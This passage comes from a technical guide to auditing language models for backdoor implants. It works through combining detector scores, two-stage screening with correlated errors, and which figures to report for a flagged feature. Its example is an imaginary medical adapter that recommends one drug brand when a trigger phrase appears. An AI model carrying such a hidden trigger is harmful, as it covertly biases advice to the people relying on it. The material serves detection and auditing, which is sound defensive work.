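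| Correlation between the scores | Combined likelihood ratio when each alone is 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 23 |
| 0.97 | 21 |

The auditor must measure r separately for harmless and implanted cases. In a mixed test set, the scores of two good detectors are correlated because both detectors give implanted cases higher scores. If half the cases have an implant, and an implant raises each score by four standard deviations, the overall correlation would be 0.8 even if the detectors' errors were independent. The correlation of 0.99 that Johnston and colleagues reported can't be used as r either, because it is a correlation between AUROCs.

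Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect their method to make different errors from detectors that use activations, because it relies on changes to the weights. They have not yet measured how much the errors overlap.

### A screen in two stages

Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 public models, of which 100 have an implant. A test of the weights that takes little compute flags 90% of the implanted models and 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 implanted models and 1,998 harmless ones, a precision of 4.3%.

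The auditor then runs a causal test on each flagged model. Using new prompts, they steer with the model's most suspicious feature and check whether this produces unexpected behaviour more often than steering with matched control features. Suppose 80% of implanted models and 1% of harmless ones would fail this test. If its errors are independent of the first test's, 72 implanted models and about 20 harmless ones fail both, and precision rises to 78%. The likelihood ratios are 45 for the first test and 80 for the causal test, and multiplying the prior odds by both gives the same precision.

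The errors may instead have a shared cause. Suppose a company has openly fine-tuned a model to talk like a pirate. The screening test flags the large change in its weights, and steering with the new feature produces pirate talk, so the model fails both tests although nothing is hidden. In every row of the table below, 1% of harmless models would fail the causal test. The rows differ only in how much of that 1% the screening test had already flagged.

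| Harmless flagged models that fail the causal test | False findings | Likelihood ratio of the causal test after a flag | Final precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 20 | 80 | 78% |
| 10% | 200 | 8 | 26% |
| 50% (greatest possible overlap) | 999 | 1.6 | 6.7% |

In all three rows, the causal test is equally accurate on harmless models in general. But precision depends on its accuracy on harmless models that the initial test has already flagged, so the auditor has to measure it on those. If 30 such models all passed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be 9.5%, close to the rate in the middle row. The auditor would have to screen about 1,500 harmless models to find 30, since the initial test flags only 2% of them.

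Running the causal test on new prompts guards against features that stood out only by chance, but it does not help with the pirate model, whose unusual feature is real. In that case, the auditor needs a description of what the fine-tuning was for, or control models fine-tuned for the same purpose.

### What to state about a flagged feature

Readers can judge a flagged feature only if the auditor gives the figures behind the flag. The table lists six items, with entries from an imaginary audit of a medical adapter that recommends one brand of drug when a certain phrase appears.

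| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | What the auditor searched, and the assumed base rates | One adapter from a public hub; results given for base rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Reference set | What counted as normal, and how it differs from the suspect data | 4,000 medical documents in the same prompt format, none with the phrase |
| Number of tests | Every feature, layer, threshold and score tried, including abandoned analyses | 65,536 features × 3 layers × 2 scores = 393,216 |
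| Controls | Results of the same search where no implant is present | None of 19 harmless medical fine-tunes had as high a top score (p = 5%) |
| Confirmation data | Results on data that played no part in choosing the feature | The feature fired on 460 of 500 new prompts with the phrase and 3 of 500 without |
| Causal effect | The change in behaviour, the strength of the intervention and the effect of matched control features | Removing the feature cut brand recommendations from 80 to 12 in 100; removing any of 99 equally active features left at least 71 (p = 1%) |

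The auditor must not multiply the p-values in the example or read them as the probability that the adapter is harmless. To combine the evidence, the auditor also needs to know how often implanted models give such results and how much the errors of the different tests overlap. If nobody has measured the overlap, the auditor can report the final precision twice, once assuming independent errors and once assuming heavily shared ones, as in the two-stage screen.

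An auditor who has not found the trigger for a behaviour cannot measure how removing the feature affects that behaviour, and has to leave that item empty. The entry for causal effect should then give the steering results with their controls and state that nobody has observed the behaviour without steering.
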